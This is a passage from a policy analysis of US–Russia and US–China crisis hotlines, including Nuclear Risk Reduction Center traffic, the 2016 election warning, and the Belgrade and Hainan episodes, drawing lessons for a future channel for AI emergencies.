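Jody Daniel, the center's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the message counts for 2017 to 2022. The table combines incoming and outgoing messages for 2017 and 2022. It excludes a handful of cyber notices, a category Washington and Moscow added in 2013.

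| Agreement | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 2,207 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1,191 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 46 | 180 |
| Two treaties on nuclear explosions | 16 | 16 |
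| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 12 | 0 |
| Service and miscellaneous | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 6,258 | 4,976 |

New START accounted for about two-fifths of the messages in 2022, or nearly six a day. Much of the rest had little to do with Moscow, because the US center serves more than 50 other partners. The center was renamed the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021. Operators at both ends test the line between Washington and Moscow every two hours.

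Over the six years, the center handled some 33,000 messages, of which only 76 fell under "service and miscellaneous", and many of those presumably concerned maintenance. The staff have therefore had a great deal of practice with familiar forms but very little with the kind of unplanned message an emergency might require.

### The alert message of 2001 and the lost notice of 1995

On September 11, 2001, the American center had to send an unplanned message. After the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States put its forces on high alert, which Russian intelligence was almost certain to notice. The military's link from the Pentagon to Moscow was down. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a short message through the center instead. It gave the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia". President Putin was the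 first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day, and he offered help.

Like Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, this one explained a military movement that Moscow could already see, and the news from New York made the explanation easy to believe. Nobody can say whether Russia would have reacted badly without the message. But the episode shows that the center can carry messages no treaty requires, and that a second line in a different building was useful.

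Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket. The scientists had told the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the Defense Ministry or the missile-warning crews. When the crews detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

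The two writers think it fair to assume that a notice through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That is plausible, because the center is inside the Defense Ministry and routinely handles such notices. But someone there would still have had to pass it on to the radar crews, and since nobody knows how the original notice got lost, this one might have been lost too. The Norwegians did everything expected of a sender. Their warning was accurate and early, but the Russian government didn't get it to the radar crews.

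### Thirty minutes before the Oreshnik

On November 21, 2024, Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried a non-nuclear payload, and the Pentagon said its design was based on that of a Russian intercontinental missile. Anyone who saw the launch had reason to worry about what the missile carried and where it was going.

Both governments say that Russia gave warning through the centers. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reports that Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said Moscow had sent an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before the launch. Sabrina Singh, the Pentagon's deputy press secretary, confirmed in a briefing published by the U.S. Department of War that Russia had notified the United States "briefly before the launch". When a reporter asked how much notice there had been, she didn't give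 a number of minutes. The 30-minute figure therefore comes from Russia, though nothing the Americans said conflicts with it.

The Russian explanation changed slightly over the next few days. On November 22 Peskov said that Russia had no duty to report the launch, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, but that its center "operates automatically" and had sent a warning, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. Two days later, in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, he called the notice a responsible move on Russia's part. The two statements are hard to reconcile if a machine sent the warning by itself, but perhaps "automatically" meant only that the staff followed a standing procedure without needing a decision from the top. Peskov seems to have been right about the legal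 duty, since the 1988 agreement covers intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and the INF Treaty, which had dealt with intermediate-range ones, ended in 2019.

The 1988 agreement requires 24 hours' notice of a test, but half an hour was probably enough for a duty officer in Washington to tell the people watching the sensors that one missile was about to fly and that it was not aimed at the United States. They could then check the claim by tracking the missile.

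The notice also made it safer for Russia to use the launch as a threat. In a televised speech that day, Putin presented the launch as a reply to Ukrainian strikes on Russia with American and British-French missiles. He wanted the weapon to alarm Western governments, but he didn't want them to mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack, and the center helped prevent that mistake. A channel for preventing accidents may therefore make deliberate threats less risky.

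Russia used the Oreshnik again in January 2026. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) found it unclear whether Moscow had given notice that time, while TWZ's *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large Scale Attack* reported that some analysts thought it had. Because such notice is voluntary, the other side cannot count on receiving it or infer anything from its absence.

### What outlasted New START

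The United States sent 1,182 New START notifications about nuclear forces in 2022 and received 891, about as many as in earlier years, despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February. Russian leaders were making veiled nuclear threats at the time, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notifications helped clear up possible misreadings of how those forces were moving.

Most of this traffic ended because of a political decision. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine's defense. Russia stopped sending notifications under the treaty, while the United States kept sending its own until June 2023, hoping to draw Russia back. In 2022, New START had accounted for 2,073 of the 2,089 messages that the center counted under bilateral U.S.-Russian nuclear treaties.

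Launch notices and tests of the line continued. Both governments said they would keep using the centers for the 1988 launch agreement, and Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in 2023 that the two sides still tested their channels periodically. The suspension of another treaty didn't affect the launch agreement because the two sides had decided in May 1988 to separate launch notices from the larger arms talks. The launch agreement has no end date, and either side must give 12 months' notice to leave it. The same terms apply to the agreement on the centers and to the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), under which each side announces one large exercise with heavy bombers a year, at least 14 days ahead.

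New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, but that the United States never responded. Twelve days after the treaty expired, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of no informal agreement to respect the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

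The launch notices have apparently survived even this. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states, especially those with nuclear weapons, to announce long-range missile tests and space launches at least a day ahead. Российская газета's *США совместно с 40 странами призвали заранее информировать о запусках ракет* (2026) says that they asked for the launch location, missile class and direction. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the demand legally unfounded and muddled. But it said the appeal didn't concern Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but the ministry is unlikely to have invented this, since Washington would know at once that it was false.

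The line between the centers still works, as far as outsiders can tell, but it carries much less than it did. The American center has plenty of other work, because more than half of its messages in 2022 came under agreements that the end of New START doesn't affect. But operators on the Moscow line now handle only launch notices, tests and occasional other messages, and the people who translate and distribute New START messages no longer get the six a day they used to.

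### The center that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to a more ambitious arrangement, a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked side by side and shared information on missile launches from both countries' early-warning systems. If a Russian radar crew had seen another unexplained rocket, a Russian officer there could have asked an American colleague what the US satellites showed.

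The U.S.-Russian Joint Data Exchange Center never opened. Negotiators could not agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable if something went wrong, and by the time they might have settled these questions, the two governments had little interest in sharing a building.

The joint center would have made notifications easier to believe, which is where the existing centers are weakest. A launch notice is only a government's statement about its own plans. The joint center would have added data from the other side's instruments, including data on launches by third countries. An AI version might let each government's specialists examine the technical traces of an intrusion and judge for themselves whether a rival had lost control of a system. But this would also show the rival what those specialists can detect, which is a more serious obstacle than taxes were for the joint center.

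### How far routine helps

Gottemoeller and Zhukov base their case for the centers on habit. A message helps only if somebody picks it up, processes it and passes it to the right agency quickly, and people who do this several times a day are likely to do it well in a crisis too. Routine messages also carry little political risk. Sending a launch notice during a quarrel doesn't look weak, because the notice isn't a favor or a concession, and both governments kept sending them during the war in Ukraine. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START and can be expected to think well of the system it used, but the counts for 2022 support her argument.

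The centers mostly carry kinds of messages that the governments have already defined, but there have been exceptions. The staff delivered the alert message of 2001 and the Oreshnik notice, though both fell outside any treaty. Both were easy for the recipients to handle, because the first was only a couple of sentences long and the second announced a missile launch, which the centers had been doing for 36 years.

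A stronger objection is that the routine itself depends on treaties. Most of the practice on the Moscow line came from New START, and that practice stopped within months once Russia decided to use the treaty as leverage. The launch agreement lasted. It is short, has no end date, requires little, and gives neither side much to bargain with. A government that wanted an AI channel to survive a dispute would do better to copy that agreement than New START.

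An AI channel would also need routine messages for its operators to send. Missile tests are frequent, harmless events that both sides have reason to announce, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Operators might send notices of large planned tests of AI agents on live networks, if companies agreed to disclose them. China may be harder to persuade than Russia was. Gottemoeller and Zhukov warn that the Chinese government isn't used to routine communication without constant supervision from above. If duty officers needed permission for every form, the centers would lose most of the speed that makes them useful.

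For real emergencies, Karson and Koh suggest agreeing in advance on a special notification that the system would flag immediately, so that the receiving government would know to put it ahead of everything else. They would model an AI center on the nuclear ones, but with a technical specialist as deputy instead of an Air Force officer. This change in staff matters more than the form of the notification, because a duty officer can check a launch notice against a radar track, but a report that an AI system has escaped its operators has to be read by someone who can tell whether the technical details make sense.

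## The 2013 US–Russia cyber link and the 2016 election warning

In June 2013, the United States and Russia expanded the role of the NRRCs to include questions about computer break-ins. The country that suffers a break-in often can't tell whether a government ordered it, and the same is true of an AI intrusion. Neither side used the new channel until October 2016, when it carried a warning about interference in the US presidential election.

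### The three parts of the agreement

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the arrangement on June 17, 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland. Their *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) is about a page long and concerns threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies. The clumsy wording was a compromise. According to *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center, the Americans wanted to discuss threats to the technology itself, such as break-ins. The Russians added threats in its use, which for them include what people publish online.

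The first part of the agreement connects the two countries' computer emergency response teams without involving diplomats. These teams of technicians collect reports of malicious software and help victims deal with it. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes a continuing exchange of technical details about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country's territory, so that each team could block a threat before it did much damage.

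The NRRCs handled more serious incidents. If a break-in was "of national concern", either government could send a formal inquiry through the centers, and their duty officers would pass it to whichever agency could answer it. This was meant to keep a government from misreading an incident and overreacting.

The third part is a secure telephone line for a crisis already under way. It connects the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council, and the two governments planned to build it into the secure system that carries the hotline. Both officials are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly and should understand the technical side better than a president.

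The joint statement commits the two governments to much less than the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents does. It authorizes urgent messages but doesn't require either government to report an incident or answer an inquiry, and it contains no procedure for checking an answer. It is also unclear how much of the arrangement existed when the presidents announced it. They described the channel between the response teams as already established, but according to the White House fact sheet, the Americans were still arranging it.

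The presidents also set up a working group, which met in Washington on November 21–22, 2013. Michael Daniel, the White House coordinator, and Nikolay Klimashin, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, chaired the group. They held the two posts connected by the new telephone line. The group planned to meet again in Russia in 2014, but after the conflict over Ukraine began, the Obama administration froze the joint commission to which it belonged. The channels remained, but the regular meetings where officials might have learned to use them had stopped.

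### The message of October 31, 2016

In 2016, US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was behind the theft of the Democratic National Committee emails that WikiLeaks published. Someone was also scanning US states' election computer systems, and White House officials feared that hackers would alter voter registration lists and cause chaos at the polls.

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which later investigated the government's response, counted at least five direct warnings to Moscow before the election. The public version of its report contains almost nothing about one of them, from Secretary of State John Kerry to Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov. The table shows the other four.

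| Date (2016) | Warning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 4 | CIA Director John Brennan to Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), by telephone | A denial and a promise to tell Putin |
| September 5 | Obama to Putin, in person at a summit in China | An "energetic" denial |
| October 7 | National Security Adviser Susan Rice to the Russian ambassador, with a letter from Obama | About a week later, a denial and a reminder that Russia is a nuclear power |
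| October 31 | A message through the NRRCs | A denial and a statement that Russia was a victim too |

Russia responded in much the same way whichever channel the United States used. According to PBS's *Facing a Russian Cyber Attack, Obama Officials Struggled to Respond*, Brennan usually heard back within an hour when he asked Bortnikov to pass a message to Putin, but this time he never learned how Putin had reacted. By October 31, the Russians almost certainly knew about the American complaint. Rice told the Senate committee that the US side considered the message delivered when the two presidents met in September.

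Neither government has published the full text of the October message. CyberScoop quotes a White House statement that it concerned malicious activity "targeting U.S. state election-related systems". A senior official gave NBC News one sentence from the message: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." NBC Philadelphia reports that in the next sentence the United States promised to hold Russia to those standards.

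McClure (2016), in *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling*, notes that the message appeared to avoid naming Russia as the culprit. But the Senate committee found that it alluded to the US government's public statement of October 7, which had blamed the Russian government for the stolen emails. The message therefore accused Russia indirectly, in a way the Russians would have easily understood.

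Officials gave two explanations for choosing the NRRCs, and the two don't fit together very well. Rice told the committee that using the link was not an escalation. Russia had often complained that Washington didn't raise such matters through the standard official channels, and the link was one. But another official, whom McClure quotes, said that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging", which suggests that the unusual route was meant to impress Moscow. James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces, called the move "a dramatic step", according to The Independent. Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, played down the link as an ordinary line that heads of state use for telephone calls, a description VOA rated false.

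There may have been a more practical reason. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) points out that governments prefer writing when exact wording matters, and that the Moscow–Washington hotline probably seemed too dramatic. The NRRCs were the remaining option. The same article argues that a call between the foreign ministers would have suited a warning better, because the cyber link was meant for technical information about actual intrusions.

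The new telephone line seems to have played no part, although its purpose was to manage a cyber crisis. Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, was still the American official designated under the 2013 agreement to talk to Moscow. The White House had good reasons for secrecy, and Rice wanted very few people to know about the most sensitive intelligence. The Senate committee found that Daniel did not see it until after the election, so he could not have explained what his own government knew if his Russian counterpart had called in September.

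### What Moscow answered and what the warning achieved

The Senate committee knows of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, and only three were substantive. The others were presumably acknowledgments of receipt and similar formalities. After its first warning, the United States sent technical information about the malicious activity. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had suffered some of the same attacks.

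Russian officials later described their answers as much fuller than that. Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, said Moscow had given "exhaustive answers" and Washington never followed up on them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals US Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). The Foreign Ministry went further and claimed the Americans had been satisfied with what they received, according to Sputnik's *CIA Claims of Russian Interference in US Election 'Totally Absurd'* (2017). That is hard to believe, since the Obama administration announced measures against Russia on December 29, 2016, and linked them partly to the hacking.

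American officials disagreed about whether the warning had worked. In mid-November James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". CyberScoop's account suggests that he was counting from the public accusation of October 7, in which case the decline may have begun before the NRRC message. Rice thought deterrence had probably had some effect, because Russia could have done more and chose not to, but she admitted that nobody could be completely sure. According to emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016), a senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled", with no clear line that Russia must not cross and no clear consequences.

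McClure separates two possible aims. If the Americans wanted to prevent tampering with the vote, they seem to have succeeded, because nobody found systematic interference with the count. If they wanted to stop the leaks of stolen emails, they acted months too late. Even the success is uncertain, because it is unclear whether Russia ever planned to alter votes. The October 31 message also came eight days before the election and after at least four other warnings, so its effect can't be isolated.

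### A line for questions, used for an accusation

The governments had built the link especially for asking "Is this you?" and saying "This is not us," which are useful messages when there is a misunderstanding to clear up. In 2016, there probably wasn't one. If US intelligence was right, the Russian government knew what it had done and what Washington objected to, and it had strong reason to deny it. Moscow would have sent the same denial if US intelligence was wrong, so Washington could learn almost nothing from the answer.

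The Americans also had no good way of checking it. A state election office that notices a computer probing its voter database can see the computer's internet address, but not who is using it. Hackers rent servers under false names and take over other people's computers, often in a third country. An investigator has to ask the server's owner who rented it, how they paid and where they logged in from. If the server is in Russia, the investigator needs help from the Russian authorities, who were the suspects in 2016, to get those records.

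To get a useful answer, Washington would have had to send the addresses, the exact times, samples of any malicious software and a description of what the intruders did. Russian specialists could then have searched their own records for the same events. Moscow would have had to send those records and report whether anyone had shut the machines down. The Americans could have compared the Russian records with their own and watched whether the probing stopped. Such records might identify a customer, but they would rarely show who had given the order.

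The first American message seems to have contained little of this. Khramov called it "vaguely-worded" and said it repeated press reports. By his account, a second request with specific addresses arrived in early 2017. He had an interest in making the Americans look careless, but the Senate committee confirms that the technical information came separately from the first warning. If his date is right, Moscow received the details only after the election.

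American officials could not send the Russians most of the evidence that had persuaded them. Brennan often delivered the most sensitive reports by word of mouth, even to other American officials. Showing such intelligence to the Russians could have revealed how the CIA got it. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017) acknowledges that, for the same reason, the agencies can rarely make public the full basis for their conclusions.

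The evidence a government can release is much easier to dispute. On December 29, 2016, the US government published the Department of Homeland Security's *GRIZZLY STEPPE* (2016), a technical report meant to help network operators recognize Russian attacks, but outside experts considered it inconsistent and not very useful. The following June, Putin suggested that American hackers could have planted the evidence against Russia, according to a Reuters report that the blogger Dissent (2017) reposted in *U.S. hackers could have framed Russia in election hack*. Putin had an interest in saying so, but hackers can leave false traces, and a list of IP addresses can't rule that out.

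Russian diplomats say they would prefer joint fact-finding to accusations. In Newsweek's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022), Artur Lyukmanov of the Russian Foreign Ministry called for the responsible agencies of both countries to investigate incidents directly and leave aside "unsubstantiated assessments". This is close to the purpose of the 2013 agreement, and it would work for crimes that neither government wanted. But when one of the governments is the suspect, a joint investigation lets it learn what the victim knows and delay the result.

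Each side later tried to use the exchange in public. Officials in Washington described the message to reporters within weeks, and a blogger at emptywheel objected that leaked criticism of a crisis message could damage the channel. In 2018, a senior official at the FSB's computer incident center said that Russia was ready to publish the correspondence (The Moscow Times, *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'*, 2018). Lavrov made the same offer a year later and complained that the Trump administration had refused (The Moscow Times, 2019). Publication would have shown that Moscow denied the charge, which was already known. Officials who expect their messages to be published will probably admit less in them.

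An AI emergency would often suit the 2013 design better than the election did. A country that finds an unknown AI system in its networks can sensibly ask "Is this yours?", because the other government may not know and may have to ask its companies. The company that runs the system may also have records of what it did and when, and these would be easier to share than an intelligence service's secrets. But the inquiry would need to include the technical details from the start so that the company could recognize its system. In 2016 the details came weeks after the first message, and a similar delay would make an inquiry about an AI system almost useless.

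### The cooperation of 2021

The two governments tried to restart their cyber talks in July 2017, when Presidents Putin and Trump met in Hamburg. Trump announced that they had discussed an "impenetrable Cyber Security unit". Members of Congress were furious, and Trump dropped the idea within days. In September 2020, Putin proposed keeping all three of the 2013 channels in continuous operation. He also suggested an agreement on incidents in cyberspace, modeled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. PIR Center found no public evidence that the two governments seriously considered such an agreement.

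Cybercrime led the United States and Russia to resume talks. In 2021, a cyberattack disrupted Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and American officials traced it to Russia. By the time Putin and President Joe Biden met in Geneva that June, the two countries had begun informal consultations on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Biden asked Putin to act against gangs operating from Russia and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he wanted off limits. Khramov led the Russian team in the talks that followed, and Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, led the American team.

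By September, the two countries had resumed work under a 1999 treaty on mutual help in criminal cases, and the United States began sending Moscow evidence about several gangs. They also revived the line between their computer emergency response teams. In January 2022, the Russian authorities arrested several members of REvil, a ransomware gang, and the FSB said it had acted at the United States' request.

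Unlike Russia's denials in 2016, the REvil arrests gave American officials a response they could partly verify, because Russia had publicly detained people using evidence the Americans had supplied. The case was also easier, since the Russian state could give up a criminal gang without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. The two governments might be able to cooperate similarly if a gang stole a powerful AI model, but the REvil case took months, and a stolen model would spread much faster.

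### The break of 2022 and the present state

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a few weeks after the arrests, and in March the United States left the talks. Russian officials have given different descriptions of what ended. In April Khramov said Washington had closed the "communication channel" on cybersecurity, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. Oleg Syromolotov, a deputy foreign minister, told TASS that the Americans had ended the Kremlin–White House dialogue that began in 2021. By December 2025, Khramov was referring to a working group of the two security councils, as TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022* reports.

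The two later descriptions agree that a set of regular talks ended. But the NRRCs went on exchanging messages about missiles, so the equipment for a cyber inquiry was still there. The White House and Russia's Security Council could still reach each other too. On March 16, 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke with the council's secretary, Nikolai Patrushev, to condemn the invasion, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Emily Horne* (2022). The two countries lost the group of specialists who had spent months working on each other's requests and would have known whom to ask about a new one.

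In December 2025, Khramov said that cooperation against cybercriminals could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). He still held the post he had in 2017, when he described the American requests about the election, so Russia at least has an official who remembers both the failure of 2016 and the cooperation of 2021.

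In June 2026 Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the hotlines between Russia and the United States were still working. Vesti, a Russian state news site, quotes him on the surviving arrangements for missile launches and large exercises, but not on the cyber link. In October he saw no conditions for talks with Washington on strategic stability, according to the newspaper Vedomosti, although the two countries' intelligence services were discussing the release of prisoners. These remarks leave it unclear whether a cyber inquiry sent through the NRRCs would now get a prompt answer from someone qualified.

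The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Russia was in talks with both the United States and China about limiting AI in nuclear arsenals. Such limits might prevent some emergencies, but the three governments would still need a way to warn each other about the rest.

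## The US–China leader line and Defense Telephone Link, 1998 to 2022

Washington and Beijing opened a direct line between their leaders in 1998, 35 years after the Moscow–Washington hotline. They later added a line between their defense ministries and another for cybercrime. Officials regularly use the defense line for routine business, but in most crises Chinese officials have delayed talking or not talked at all. The usual accounts of hotlines ringing unanswered in Beijing are still wrong on several details.

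### A telephone between presidents

The talks on a leader line followed a confrontation in March 1996, when China fired missiles near Taiwan to intimidate the island's leaders and the United States sent two naval battle groups. In 1997, at a press conference with Chinese President Jiang Zemin, President Clinton promised a hotline that would make it "easier to confer at a moment's notice", according to the text posted by the USC US-China Institute. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and her Chinese counterpart signed the agreement during her visit to China, which began on April 29, 1998. The line, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the Direct Secure Telephone Link, carries speech, unlike the text link to Moscow.

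China opened a similar line to the Kremlin within days. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese-Russian Hotline Established* (1998), the Kremlin line was the first direct line between the Chinese leadership and a foreign leader.

Clinton first used the US–China line on May 25, 1998, at 9:51 a.m., late evening in Beijing. India had just tested nuclear weapons, and he and Jiang discussed South Asia for 40 minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998). The call was a promising start but an easy one, because neither president had anything to explain or apologize for.

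The Jamestown Foundation's 2024 study *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* finds that presidential-level calls need lengthy bureaucratic approval and have a 48-hour window for a response, so "at a moment's notice" now looks optimistic.

### How to arrange a call on the defense line

The United States proposed a military line in 2003, and Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed on one in September 2007, according to SpaceWar's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. Officials signed the agreement on the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) in Shanghai on February 29, 2008. The Chinese ministry didn't disclose the details, but Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008) reported that the line was meant to let defense leaders contact each other instantly, especially in emergencies. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) describes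 the first test call that April, in which Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defense minister.

In 2014, the two ministries agreed to notify each other of major military activities. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014) is much more limited than the nuclear notification agreements between Washington and Moscow, despite its similar title. One annex covers briefings on policy papers and speeches, and the other covers invitations to watch military exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Neither annex covers missile launches, and everything in the memorandum is voluntary.

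The ministries added video calls to the DTL in 2015, along with an annex on how to use it in a military crisis. The USC US-China Institute has the text, which sets out these steps:

1. The ministry that wants a call sends a written proposal. In Washington this is a job for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and in Beijing for the Defense Ministry's Foreign Affairs Office. The proposal names the caller and the person the caller wants to reach, gives the reason for the call, and suggests a time and an alternative. It also specifies voice, video or an ordinary unsecured telephone.
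2. The other ministry replies in writing within 24 hours, saying yes or no.
3. If the person isn't available, or the two sides can't agree on a time, either of them can propose a stand-in or a more junior official.
4. The two officials talk, preferably within 48 hours of the proposal.

The proposing side should also give 48 hours' notice for an ordinary call. Karson and Koh present this as a requirement for DTL calls in general, but the annex makes an exception: "During a crisis, a call may be requested without advance notice."

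The exception may not save much time. The caller doesn't have to give notice, but the other side still has 24 hours to reply, and the target for the call itself is still 48 hours. If an American general asked for a call at noon on Monday because a Chinese ship had collided with a US destroyer, the Chinese ministry could agree at noon on Tuesday and put an officer on the line at noon on Wednesday without missing any deadline in the annex. It could also refuse, since the mechanism is voluntary, and the annex doesn't specify who decides whether there is a crisis.

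Waiting for permission can take longer than any of these periods. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, says Chinese military officials are generally reluctant to start a discussion with Americans unless the political leadership has explicitly authorized it. Even a call that goes through may reach someone with little power. In 2024 the Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so he could pass on a warning but had no real authority to act on it.

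The DTL's equipment resembles a hotline, but its calls are arranged more like meetings. This works well enough when nothing is urgent. On August 27, 2021, for example, a Pentagon official and a Chinese major general held a secure video conference over the link. It was the two militaries' first contact on managing risk since President Biden took office seven months earlier, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *First Military Contact Between US and China Took Place on August 27*.

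Much less is public about the cybercrime line. In May 2014, the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the military, and China walked out of a joint working group on cybersecurity. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), a survey of the US–China channels, reports that the two governments set up a hotline on cybercrime and related issues in 2016. It describes no emergency in which anyone used the line.

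### Belgrade, May 1999: a week's wait

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said the planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. Many Chinese people believed the attack was deliberate, and crowds besieged the US embassy in Beijing.

Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days. The records from that week fit Freeman and McFarland's account better and suggest that for most of the week Clinton was waiting for Jiang to call.

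Clinton sent Jiang a letter of condolence on May 9, according to the Nautilus Institute's press digest, *NAPSNet Daily Report 10 May, 1999* (1999). The next day a reporter at the White House asked whether Jiang was snubbing the president. Press secretary Joe Lockhart replied that Clinton had sent a message offering to talk by telephone when Jiang was ready, and that "the ball would be in his court". When another reporter asked on May 12 if Jiang had signaled that he would take a call, Lockhart said "the phone has not rung", according to the White House (1999) transcript.

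Some evidence suggests that Clinton had tried to telephone first. On May 11, Defense Secretary William Cohen told senators that the Chinese should accept the president's apology and "answer his phone calls", according to the Nautilus Institute (1999). Cohen may have been speaking loosely, or Clinton may have tried to call over the weekend and Lockhart preferred not to describe the attempt. The transcripts don't mention an unanswered call on the new secure line.

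Jiang chose not to talk to Clinton yet, although he was available and there was no technical problem. He talked to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, by telephone on May 10.

The wait ended on May 13, when the Chinese ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, visited the White House and said Jiang was ready to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*. The presidents spoke on May 14, a week after the bombing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) stresses that Clinton requested the call and apologized again, but it doesn't say which line they used.

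The delay held up the leaders' conversation much more than it held up information. The US ambassador in Beijing delivered an official apology within two days of the bombing, and American officials publicly explained the targeting mistake. Jiang had the American explanation long before he talked to Clinton, but Clinton waited a week to hear Jiang's response directly from him.

### Hainan, April 2001: about twelve hours

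On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The most dangerous moments were over before any diplomat made a phone call. Shane Osborn, the American pilot, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026) that the pilot of a second Chinese fighter moved in behind his plane and asked permission to shoot it down, but controllers refused. Osborn also says that he radioed for permission to land, using the emergency frequency, and got no answer. An acknowledgment of receipt would have shown whether the base had heard him, which American officials never established, and part of the later quarrel was about whether he had landed without permission.

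The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, started trying to reach the Chinese Foreign Ministry that morning. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official for East Asia, recalls that the ministry received Prueher at seven in the evening, almost 12 hours after the event. Prueher remembers that the ministry didn't accept his calls, then urgently summoned him at about nine. Both accounts put the first contact on the same day, which conflicts with the claim by Pacific Forum (2022), a think tank, that China answered no calls for 24 hours. The Taipei Times (2001) reported a figure of more than 32 hours from Prueher's news conference, but this was how long China had kept the crew out of contact.

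These were ordinary calls from an embassy to a ministry. Pacific Forum says the presidential hotline wasn't used, and the DTL didn't exist yet. The unanswered calls in 2001 are therefore some evidence of how ready the Chinese government was to talk, but they didn't test either line. According to Johnson, Chinese officials later complained that the matter should have been handled at a much higher level, perhaps between the presidents, and they resented an early American public statement.

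Part of the delay had ordinary causes. It was a Sunday, and Johnson found that the Chinese government apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations center. Most senior leaders, including Jiang, were reportedly out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Prueher adds that Chinese officials like to have a plan before they start talking.

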